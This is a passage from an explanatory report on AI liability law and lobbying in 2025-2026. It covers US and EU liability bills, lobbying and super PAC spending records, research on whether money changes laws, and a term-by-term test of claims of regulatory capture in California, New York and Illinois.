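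Senators Peter Welch of Vermont and Angus King of Maine joined as co-sponsors of the AI LEAD Act in March 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* page listed no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it.

### Rogue agents and the CLAIM Act

In the autumn of 2026, attention moved from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Trump administration began using liability as an argument against regulation. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, thought existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that safety was best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate."

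Existing law may not deliver that. Few precedents settle how careful a developer must be with an agent, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business that deploys it. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to software. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, and yet "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning applies best where the developer took ordinary care and the agent caused harm anyway, since a careless developer can still face a negligence suit.

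Two proposals from that month address the gap in different ways.

| Proposal | Harm it covers | What the plaintiff would have to show | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Hacking by AI agents | The developer failed to put reasonable limits on the model's hacking abilities | Introduced in the Senate |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Harm caused by a developer's agents | The agent caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless | Discussion draft |

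Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and Hawley wrote a bill that covers the operators of agents as well as developers and adds criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

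Representative Trahan, who had co-written the June draft that preserved common-law suits, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties, people who never dealt with the developer, to sue. These people need a statute most. If another company's agent empties someone's bank account, that person has no contract to rely on and no way to learn what precautions the developer took.

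Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability leads developers to withhold useful functions has some force here. Supporters can reply that only the developer can make agents safer at the source, and that it can pass the cost on in its prices. The administration's position makes the draft harder to dismiss, since officials who want creators to be liable would have to explain why a victim should first have to prove negligence. That position is also hard to reconcile with any federal preemption clause broad enough to bar state tort suits.

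### The European Union's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward two directives, one for each kind of liability. A directive is a law that each member state must write into its own code. The AI Liability Directive covered suits based on fault, the equivalent of negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The other directive updated 1985 rules on defective products, under which an injured person need not prove carelessness.

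In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Technology trade groups had argued that the updated product rules made a second directive unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering it through the European Parliament, accused the Commission of siding with large technology companies. The announcement came the same week that US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation in a speech in Paris, though the Commission denied bowing to American pressure. Its stated reason is credible, because the member states had made little progress on the text in more than two years. Consumer and civil-liberties groups, including the European consumer organization BEUC, asked for a replacement but did not get one.

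The product directive survived, and its final text covers software and AI systems, whether sold on a disk or over the internet. DigitalEurope, a trade group for technology companies, had opposed extending it to software. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It also drops an option that let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items, which matters most when one model injures many people.

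Industry kept some protection. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and normally lets a producer escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it does not help a person whom an AI system wrongly refuses a loan. BEUC had wanted companies to carry the burden of proof, but the directive gives plaintiffs presumptions instead. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the plaintiff shows that they are likely.

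Some of what the withdrawn directive proposed therefore survived in the product rules, at least for physical and psychological injury. The product directive had an advantage in the negotiations because it extended a system that companies, insurers and courts had worked with for almost forty years. It also covers defects that arise after release from updates or learning under the producer's control, while the AI LEAD Act leaves it unclear whether such defects are covered.

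## What lobbying filings and campaign money show

Companies and groups that lobby on bills have to report what they spend, and political committees have to report their donors. These records are good evidence of who took part in a fight over a bill but much weaker evidence of who got a clause changed, though news stories and campaigners often use them to show this.

### What the reports contain

Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company or trade group with its own lobbyists files a report every quarter. The report lists the lobbyists' names, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and one spending total rounded to the nearest $10,000. Outside lobbying firms file separately for each client. According to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, filers pick a broad category such as taxes or defense and then describe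 their work in a free-text box. Groups that lobbied on AI in 2025 chose some other category and mentioned AI in the description.

Lobbying filers usually name the bills they worked on, but they don't have to record whether they supported or opposed a bill, or how much of their lobbying spending went to it. A company that wants a safety bill strengthened and a trade group that wants it defeated can therefore file reports that look the same.

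Lobbying filings omit some activity. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying doesn't have to register, so a chief executive can call senators without being listed. The federal definition of lobbying excludes most advertisements that urge voters to contact Congress. Filers may instead choose a tax-law definition that includes such advertising and state lobbying, so two companies' totals may not be comparable.

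California and New York have their own rules.

| | Federal | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Quarterly | Quarterly | Every two months for lobbyists, twice a year for clients |
| Money | One total | Totals by type of payment, such as outside firms and staff | Totals, plus the contract with an outside firm |
| Appeals to the public to contact officials | Mostly left out | Counted | Counted |
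| Sum spent on each bill | No | No | No |

Lobbying contracts disclosed in New York can show what a group hired a firm to do. The American Innovators Network, the Andreessen Horowitz-backed group that opposed the RAISE Act, signed one with J Strategies for "hyperlocal activation services," according to Transformer. The contract covered recruiting supporters, online petitions and social media campaigns. In California, the group's filings would show only what it had paid and which bills it had worked on.

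Some other states require more informative lobbying disclosures than California. Wisconsin requires organizations to estimate the share of their lobbying time that went to each major bill, and Colorado requires lobbyists to record whether they support or oppose a bill. If California had both rules, its late amendments to SB 53 would be easier to explain.

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act took effect on January 1, 1996, five weeks before President Clinton signed Section 230. The weekly strategy meetings that AOL's lobbyist organized in 1995 fell under a 1946 law that the Supreme Court had narrowed and many lobbyists ignored, so filings can't establish whether companies lobbied Cox and Wyden. The new act, which then required reports every six months, covered the copyright negotiations of 1996 to 1998, and some reports exist. These can show that a studio or telephone company lobbied on the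 bill, but not who proposed the red-flag test.

### How much AI companies and their opponents spend

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Gold (2026) first reported the figures in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

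Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) breaks down the previous quarter by filer.

| Filer | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| TechNet | $440,000 |
| NetChoice | $60,000 |

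Lobbying totals can differ depending on who adds them up. The table's figures for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI come to $4.42 million, but POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the same companies and months. One possible reason is that a company's own total already includes what it pays outside firms, so adding the firms' reports counts that money twice. Another is that a company may file under more than one name, as OpenAI did in 2025, when its business and non-profit arm reported separately (Axios, 2025).

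Estimates of spending on AI in particular are less reliable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbying firms' AI-related income at almost $130 million for 2025, with a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. But *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) gives a Bloomberg Government figure of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the record reported for the last quarter of that year. The two analyses must have counted different things, so comparing $37.2 million with $53 million does not give a real growth rate.

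Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, about a quarter of the total, worked on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Many work for several clients, so the researchers also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups made up 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%. Unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, more than any other organization.

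This is roughly the imbalance that Olson's theory predicts, but the count can overstate or understate lobbying on AI. A lobbyist who spent one afternoon on AI counts as much as one who worked on nothing else, and a search for "data centers" misses a filer who wrote "energy infrastructure."

Large companies' totals are also a poor measure of their lobbying on AI bills because they lobby on many other subjects. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy among the subjects the biggest five lobby on. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026, although Congress was considering far more AI legislation by then. Andreessen Horowitz's $790,000 filing for the second quarter of 2025 covered digital assets as well as AI.

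Lobbying reports can omit a company's most important requests. Issue One, which campaigns against technology companies' influence, alleges that in 2026 Meta tried behind the scenes to add wording to the federal Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from claims over child safety and privacy. Its account does not identify who saw the wording. If the allegation is true, Meta asked for one of the broadest liability shields of recent years, and its quarterly report would show at most that it had lobbied on the bill.

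State totals are much smaller. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 in California, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000, according to Lima-Strong. In New York that year, the American Innovators Network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements about the RAISE Act and other bills, according to Transformer. The group's figures for the two states aren't directly comparable, because contracts show the amount agreed for their whole term, while California reports show the amount paid in a quarter.

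### A worked example: California's two chatbot bills

Lobbying reports can show which groups lobbied on a bill, but they don't include the groups' positions, which have to come from committee analyses, letters and interviews. For SB 243 and AB 1064, the companion chatbot bills of 2025, Lima-Strong combined these sources in a table covering six groups.

| Filer | Reported in California, January to June 2025 | AB 1064 | SB 243 |
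|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | Opposed | Still had concerns after the amendments |
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | Opposed | Praised the amended bill |
| CCIA | $60,000 | Opposed | Thought the amended bill more reasonable |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto |
| Common Sense Media | Over $94,000 | Supported | Supported, then withdrew |
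| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | Supported | Supported, then withdrew |

The four industry groups reported almost $500,000, roughly five times the two advocacy groups' total of about $96,000. The late amendments to SB 243 mostly favored the industry, but they left in the private right of action, which the American Innovators Network opposed. Legislators also narrowed AB 1064 but kept its main ban and its right to sue. It passed both chambers against the same opponents with the same money before Newsom vetoed it.

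A five-to-one advantage coincided with weaker bills, but it does not explain why only some clauses survived. The ratio also leaves out the governor's office, which helped shape the final SB 243 and files no lobbying reports.

The totals also stop in June, but the decisive amendments came around the end of the summer. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, told Lima-Strong that she had never before had an entity "hire new lobbyists to come on at the last minute" to fight her. Reports for July to September were due at the end of October, more than two weeks after Newsom signed one bill and vetoed the other.

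The most common mistake with such figures is to treat a group's whole total as spending on one bill. All six groups reported work on other bills. If one campaigner writes that industry spent $500,000 against AB 1064, and another writes that it spent $500,000 on SB 243, they have counted the same money twice. Dividing the money equally among bills is also a guess, since lobbyists spend more time on the bills that worry them. If the Chamber of Progress worked on 20 bills that half-year, for example, an equal split of its $200,000 would assign $10,000 to each, regardless of how much work each bill took.

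The error can even make the side that spent less on a bill appear to have spent more. If Common Sense Media had put half of its $94,000 into AB 1064 and the four industry groups had each put in 5% of their totals, Common Sense Media would have spent $47,000 on the bill and the industry groups $25,000 combined. The filings don't rule this out. The industry groups' actual spending on AB 1064 was somewhere between a few dollars and $500,000.

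Advertising records are slightly more informative because each ad shows which bill it attacks. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on digital ads that expressly opposed AB 1064. The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 on more than 90 ads about California politics in three months, but only about two dozen targeted AB 1064, and dozens of others attacked a different bill by Bauer-Kahan.

Lists of supporters and opponents also change over time. In the April and June committee analyses of SB 1047, supporters outnumbered opponents. By the final vote in August, more than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, and a Senate analysis counted over three opponents for every supporter, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The balance shifted even though the bill had become weaker, more likely because investors and trade groups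 spent the summer recruiting than because the concessions drove supporters away.

Pluribus News describes a stronger kind of evidence from another 2024 bill. The bill, by Democratic Assembly member Josh Lowenthal, would have fined social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. Filings showed that Meta, Snap and several trade groups were lobbying on it. The Senate's fiscal committee then lowered the fines and raised the legal threshold for imposing them, in amendments that closely followed Meta's recommendations. Lowenthal shelved the bill, saying the changes had defeated its purpose. The recommendations were the most useful evidence because they could be compared with the amended text. The filings helped confirm that Meta was lobbying at the time, but the amount it spent added nothing to the evidence.

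### The 2026 election

Campaign money has clearer records. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It must tell the Federal Election Commission who its donors are and which candidate each payment supported or opposed.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to data from the writer Molly White's tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public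 First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that promotes AI regulation. In August, Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that AI money from both sides also went into state elections. State races are much cheaper than federal ones, and states have passed nearly all the AI safety laws, so each dollar may matter more there than one spent on Congress.

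Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, is a type of non-profit that does not have to name its donors publicly, so its funding is another gap in the records.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the following quarter. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that all the pro-safety committees supporting him spent a total of $19 million.

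Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. On election night he told the AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you." Bores, who wrote a law that Leading the Future disliked, lost, but the group did not keep a supporter of such laws out of Congress. Whether its money decided the race cannot be known, because AI money on the other side exceeded its own and outside spending from all sources passed $40 million.

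Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. He thinks Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, and Public First wanted to show that its allies can expect help. If the threat worked, legislators elsewhere should have become more cautious. But the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously a month before the primary, while the campaign against Bores was under way. This is some evidence against a strong effect, although the threat might instead stop legislators from introducing bills, which would leave no record.

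Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In late October its network still held $34 million, according to Sledge's (2026) analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Several of the closer races went badly for the group.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican, from a Leading the Future arm and a pro-data-center PAC | Lost |
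| Montana, 1st House district | $590,428 for Aaron Flint, a Republican, from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Florida, 25th House district | $857,426 for Scott Singer, a Republican, from Public First, and $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, from Leading the Future | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, from Public First | Won |

In South Carolina, the money may have hurt Graham, because her opponent used it to call her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

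Super PACs can raise their success rates by spending small sums on certain winners, which perhaps earns some goodwill but changes no results. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing sides. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI committees together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

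These losses don't prove that voters punished AI money. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the large general-election expenditures backed Republicans, who would have struggled that year whoever supported them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also points to anger over data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. That anger is about electricity, water and land. Neither the filings nor the results show that anyone voted based on who should pay when a model causes harm.

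### Does money change laws?

Studies by political scientists and economists give better evidence of the effect of lobbying than a table of filers. The largest, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington and drew on interviews with the people lobbying on each side. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The side defending existing policy had a large advantage, because opponents need to stop a bill at only one stage.

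AI legislation fits this pattern fairly well. Companies did best when they tried to stop a measure, such as SB 1047 or New York's release ban, and lost when they needed legislators to pass one, such as the ten-year moratorium or the liability shield in Illinois. But Baumgartner and his colleagues measured whether policy on an issue changed, while much of the bargaining over liability terms concerns the contents of bills that are already going to pass. Both sides of the issues they studied also often had wealthy allies, which makes the effect of having more money harder to detect.

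*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, 2006) describes lobbying as help for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Legislators have limited time and staff, so facts, political intelligence and draft text from lobbyists let them do more on the lobbyist's issue without changing anybody's mind. The paper is a formal model and does not estimate how large this effect is. If the model is right, a record of a company meeting a friendly senator is poor evidence that the company persuaded the senator. The help still matters, because an ally with ready-made text can get a clause into a bill that would otherwise lack it. Anthropic's technical assistance on SB 53 and the draft federal bill it gave to congressional offices are subsidies in this sense.

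In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang directly estimated the effect of lobbying spending. She collected data on every federal energy bill and all the energy industry's lobbying in the 2007–2008 Congress, then fitted a model in which companies on opposing sides choose how much to spend. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy became law. The average return was still over 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

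Lobbying can be profitable even when it has little effect on whether a bill passes. If a shield from lawsuits is worth $500 million to a developer, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.46 percentage points, the developer gains $2.3 million on average, a return of 130%. Yet the lobbying would almost never change the outcome. Kang's estimate depends on her model of how companies decide, and it concerns energy, where the firms are old and the value of a tax credit is easier to calculate than the value of a savings clause.

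Research on campaign money is similarly mixed. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite effect from the one expected. Donor status had a clearer effect on access in an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, telling a randomly chosen set that the attendees were donors and the rest only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. The experiment concerned direct contributors, so its result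 may not apply to super PACs, which cannot contribute to candidates.

Amy McKay's *Buying Amendments?* (2020) is the study most relevant to bargaining over liability terms. It examined the Senate Finance Committee's work on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. McKay used plagiarism-detection software to compare interest groups' requests with the amendments senators proposed, and found a link between lobbyists' campaign contributions and the amendments that matched their requests. This does not prove that contributions bought amendments, because senators may have received money from groups they already agreed with. But the method compares individual clauses, which is where industry coalitions have won most of their concessions on AI bills. Researchers could apply it to SB 1047, for which Anthropic's requests are public, but for SB 53 they would need correspondence that California's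 legislature has declined to release.

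## Testing the charge of regulatory capture

McKay's method can connect a lobbyist's request to an amendment, but that connection doesn't prove regulatory capture, because a request can also improve a bill. Critics allege capture in two opposite ways. Safety and consumer advocates say companies weakened the bills at the public's expense, while some investors and White House officials say the leading developers promote safety rules to burden their competitors.

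### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." His examples included state limits on truck weight and occupational licenses. He later wrote that researchers should infer a law's real purpose from who gained and lost from it, regardless of its sponsors' stated aims.

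Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method finds capture almost everywhere, because any regulation redistributes income and so nearly always produces winners. They discuss a much-quoted 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer expected.

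Carpenter and Moss define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should first state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could refute. They should then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's deliberate efforts, not just its motive, plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard may miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct airline regulator, comes closest to a proven case, but even there they find the evidence of industry's role incomplete.

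Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rule or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the rule's benefits, but the rule still does more good than harm. The industries Stigler described wanted regulation, but others want less of it. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules at an industry's behest "corrosive capture." Preemption can be a tool for this, and they cite the federal banking agencies that exempted national banks from state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s.

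The hardest step is defining the public interest. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the statutes Congress has passed, but that helps little when the dispute is over what a statute should contain. Another criterion comes from the economics of liability, under which a term serves the public if it leads developers to take precautions that are worth more than they cost. An amendment moves away from the public interest if it makes such precautions less likely without saving something of similar value.

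### Interviews, news reports and public comments

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 sets of AI policy experts in January and February 2024, as the fight over SB 1047 was beginning. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy. The majority feared capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three mentioned that companies might use rules against competitors.

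The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Only four thought donations and gifts were currently important. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds," where they know more than anyone else in the room. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to define the public interest. The study records expert opinion from before any of the AI safety bills passed, so it can't show what happened to those bills.

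Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, classified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common arguments for industry's position were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that it harms the national interest. They call the situation an emergency, but write that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. A company that says a bill would stifle innovation may be right, so counting such arguments doesn't show that policy moved away from the public interest.

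A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law. This is some evidence against the theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. But the study covered public comments to federal agencies, whereas companies bargained over the AI bills mostly in private meetings with legislators and governors' staff.

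### The bills compared term by term

The table compares early and late positions in five legislative efforts. Unless a cell mentions an earlier draft, the starting point is the June 2024 text for SB 1047, the July 2025 text for SB 53, and the version passed in June 2025 for the RAISE Act. The Illinois column compares two separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act column compares the June 2026 discussion draft with the July bill. Where the record indicates who sought a change, a word in parentheses identifies them.

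| Term | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 3444, then SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | Reasonable assurance → reasonable care (industry) | Company's own framework throughout | No release at unreasonable risk → company's own framework (governor) | Recklessness, for catastrophes → ordinary negligence (both sides) | July: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
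| Timing of enforcement | Fines before harm → only after harm or imminent threat (industry) | Fines before harm throughout | Fines before harm throughout, later on narrower grounds (governor) | No fines stated → fines before harm (unclear) | July: fines and emergency orders before harm |
| Who may sue | Attorney General throughout | Attorney General and whistleblowers throughout | Attorney General throughout | SB 315 denies a new private right of action (unclear) | Common-law suits preserved → not mentioned (unclear) |
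| Highest first fine | 10% of development cost → 10% of computing cost (unclear) | $10 million → $1 million (industry) | $10 million → $1 million (governor) | None stated → $1 million (unclear) | July: $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for violating an emergency order |
| Regulator | New division → existing agency (industry) | Attorney General could change who is covered → only the legislature (industry) | No new office → office that can write rules (sponsors) | SB 315 adds registration with a state agency (unclear) | July: new Commerce under secretary |
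| Outside audits | From 2028 → from 2026 (public-interest groups) | From 2030 → none (industry) | Required in an early draft → none (industry) | None → yearly from 2028 (unclear) | Verifiers for companies with $500 million in revenue → $5 billion, plus a spending test (unclear) |
| Whistleblowers | Protected throughout | Contractors included → certain employees only (industry) | Protected in an early draft → no rule (unclear) | Protected in SB 315 | Protected → no rule (unclear) |
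| Incident reports | 72 hours throughout | Report risky thefts of model weights → only after injury (industry) | Same change for thefts (governor) | SB 315: 72 hours, thefts only after injury | 15 days → 72 hours (unclear) |
| Preemption | State guidance must fit federal guidance | Federal rule can replace incident reports | No change recorded | Act lapses if federal rules overlap → state may accept equivalent federal rules (unclear) | Laws on development, for three years → three subjects, permanently (unclear) |

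Every change that the record links only to industry weakened a term. This pattern partly reflects uneven records. California's committees summarize what opponents want, but New York's governor and the House sponsors published no comparable account of who requested which changes.

The right to sue hardly changed, apart from the Illinois shield. None of the first drafts in the table let injured people sue under the new statute, so companies never had to ask for that right to be removed. Sponsors may have left it out because they expected opposition, and comparing drafts can't reveal a concession made before the first one.

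The bills may also have become more alike because experts gradually came to agree. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared state bills with European and voluntary rules. It found that the strictest proposals had failed, while modest ones that resembled the companies' own practices had become law. It attributes the similarity to "coevolution," in which the same small circle of companies, academics and civil-society groups worked on several of these texts at about the same time.

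### The SB 1047 amendments

The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 moved at least one term away from the public interest as defined above. The June text allowed a first fine of up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million, and the state could impose it before any harm occurred. In the earlier example, the expected cost of that fine was $2.5 million, enough to make a developer buy a $1 million precaution. Under the August text, the state could collect the fine only after harm or an imminent threat. If the yearly chance of disaster is 0.5%, the expected fine falls to about $50,000, and a precaution that halves the risk reduces it by only $25,000.

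There is also good evidence that industry caused the change, because Anthropic asked for it in writing and legislators then adopted it. The evidence of intent is weaker. Carpenter and Moss require that an industry knowingly push a rule away from the public interest, but Anthropic argued that early penalties would lock in rigid rules while the science was young. That argument served the company, though legislators may also have found it persuasive.

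Industry also gave legislators useful information. The Assembly committee accepted the trade groups' complaint that developers could not assess a model before training it, and its solution made the bill stricter. *Regulatory capture and quality* uses a formal model to show that making officials immune to industry influence is not always the best policy, because an industry that expects to sway officials has more reason to produce information.

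The amendments also included audits that public-interest groups had wanted. The sponsors were probably trying to make the bill easier for Governor Newsom to sign, and three of the largest developers opposed even the weaker version. The evidence therefore supports the claim that industry influenced the penalty clause, but not that it captured the whole bill. It supports a claim of weak capture only if one rejects Anthropic's reasons. Newsom vetoed the bill, the result that Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted and Anthropic did not.

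### The RAISE redline

In New York, the public interest can also be measured by the version of the RAISE Act that both chambers of the legislature passed before Governor Hochul replaced its text. By both this measure and the economic one, her redline clearly moved the bill towards industry. It cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is too little to make the developer in the example buy the precaution.

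The public record doesn't show that industry caused the weakening of New York's bill. Companies and trade groups campaigned for a veto or for changes closer to California's law, which is evidence of effort and motive. But the redline reportedly went further than New York's main technology trade group had asked. Hochul was also an elected official with the power to veto the bill, and Carpenter and Moss think a weakening approved by elected officials is less likely to be capture than one an agency carries out by itself.

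The governor's veto power explains how she got her way but not why she wanted California's text. She may have thought that developers should face one standard in both states, an idea that has some merit whoever benefits. Companies may also have persuaded her. Both explanations could be true, and only her office's correspondence could show how much each mattered.

Some of the influence may have come from the earlier negotiation over California's SB 53. Legislators there had already cut the bill's fines and narrowed its rule on stolen model weights to answer opponents' objections. Hochul's redline copied the resulting terms, so companies did not need to win those points again in New York. If capture occurred, the best evidence is in the California negotiation, although the New York sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline and gained an office with power to write rules.

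### The Illinois shield

SB 3444 would have moved liability terms further towards industry than any other AI safety bill in the table, and the public would have gained little in return. A cap on damages would have addressed the fear of one ruinous verdict while still allowing victims some compensation.

OpenAI endorsed SB 3444, but no public record shows that it wrote or requested the bill's liability shield. Anthropic opposed the bill, so the companies it would have protected did not act together. More importantly, the shield did not become law. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public, so SB 3444 was at most an attempt at capture.

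An extreme opening proposal can still help its backers by making a moderate law look like a victory for their opponents. Audits in SB 315 start a year later than its first version proposed, and companies can redact more from what the state sees. But nobody has shown that legislators traded those terms for dropping the shield, and OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, which preserved negligence suits.

### Immunity for verifiers

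The FRONTIER Act would license private firms to judge the largest developers' safeguards and would protect those firms from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Verifiers would save on damages and insurance, and the developers who pay them would probably get lower prices. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which argues for private regulators of this general kind, warns that firms selling their services to AI companies may help them cheat on the government's goals.

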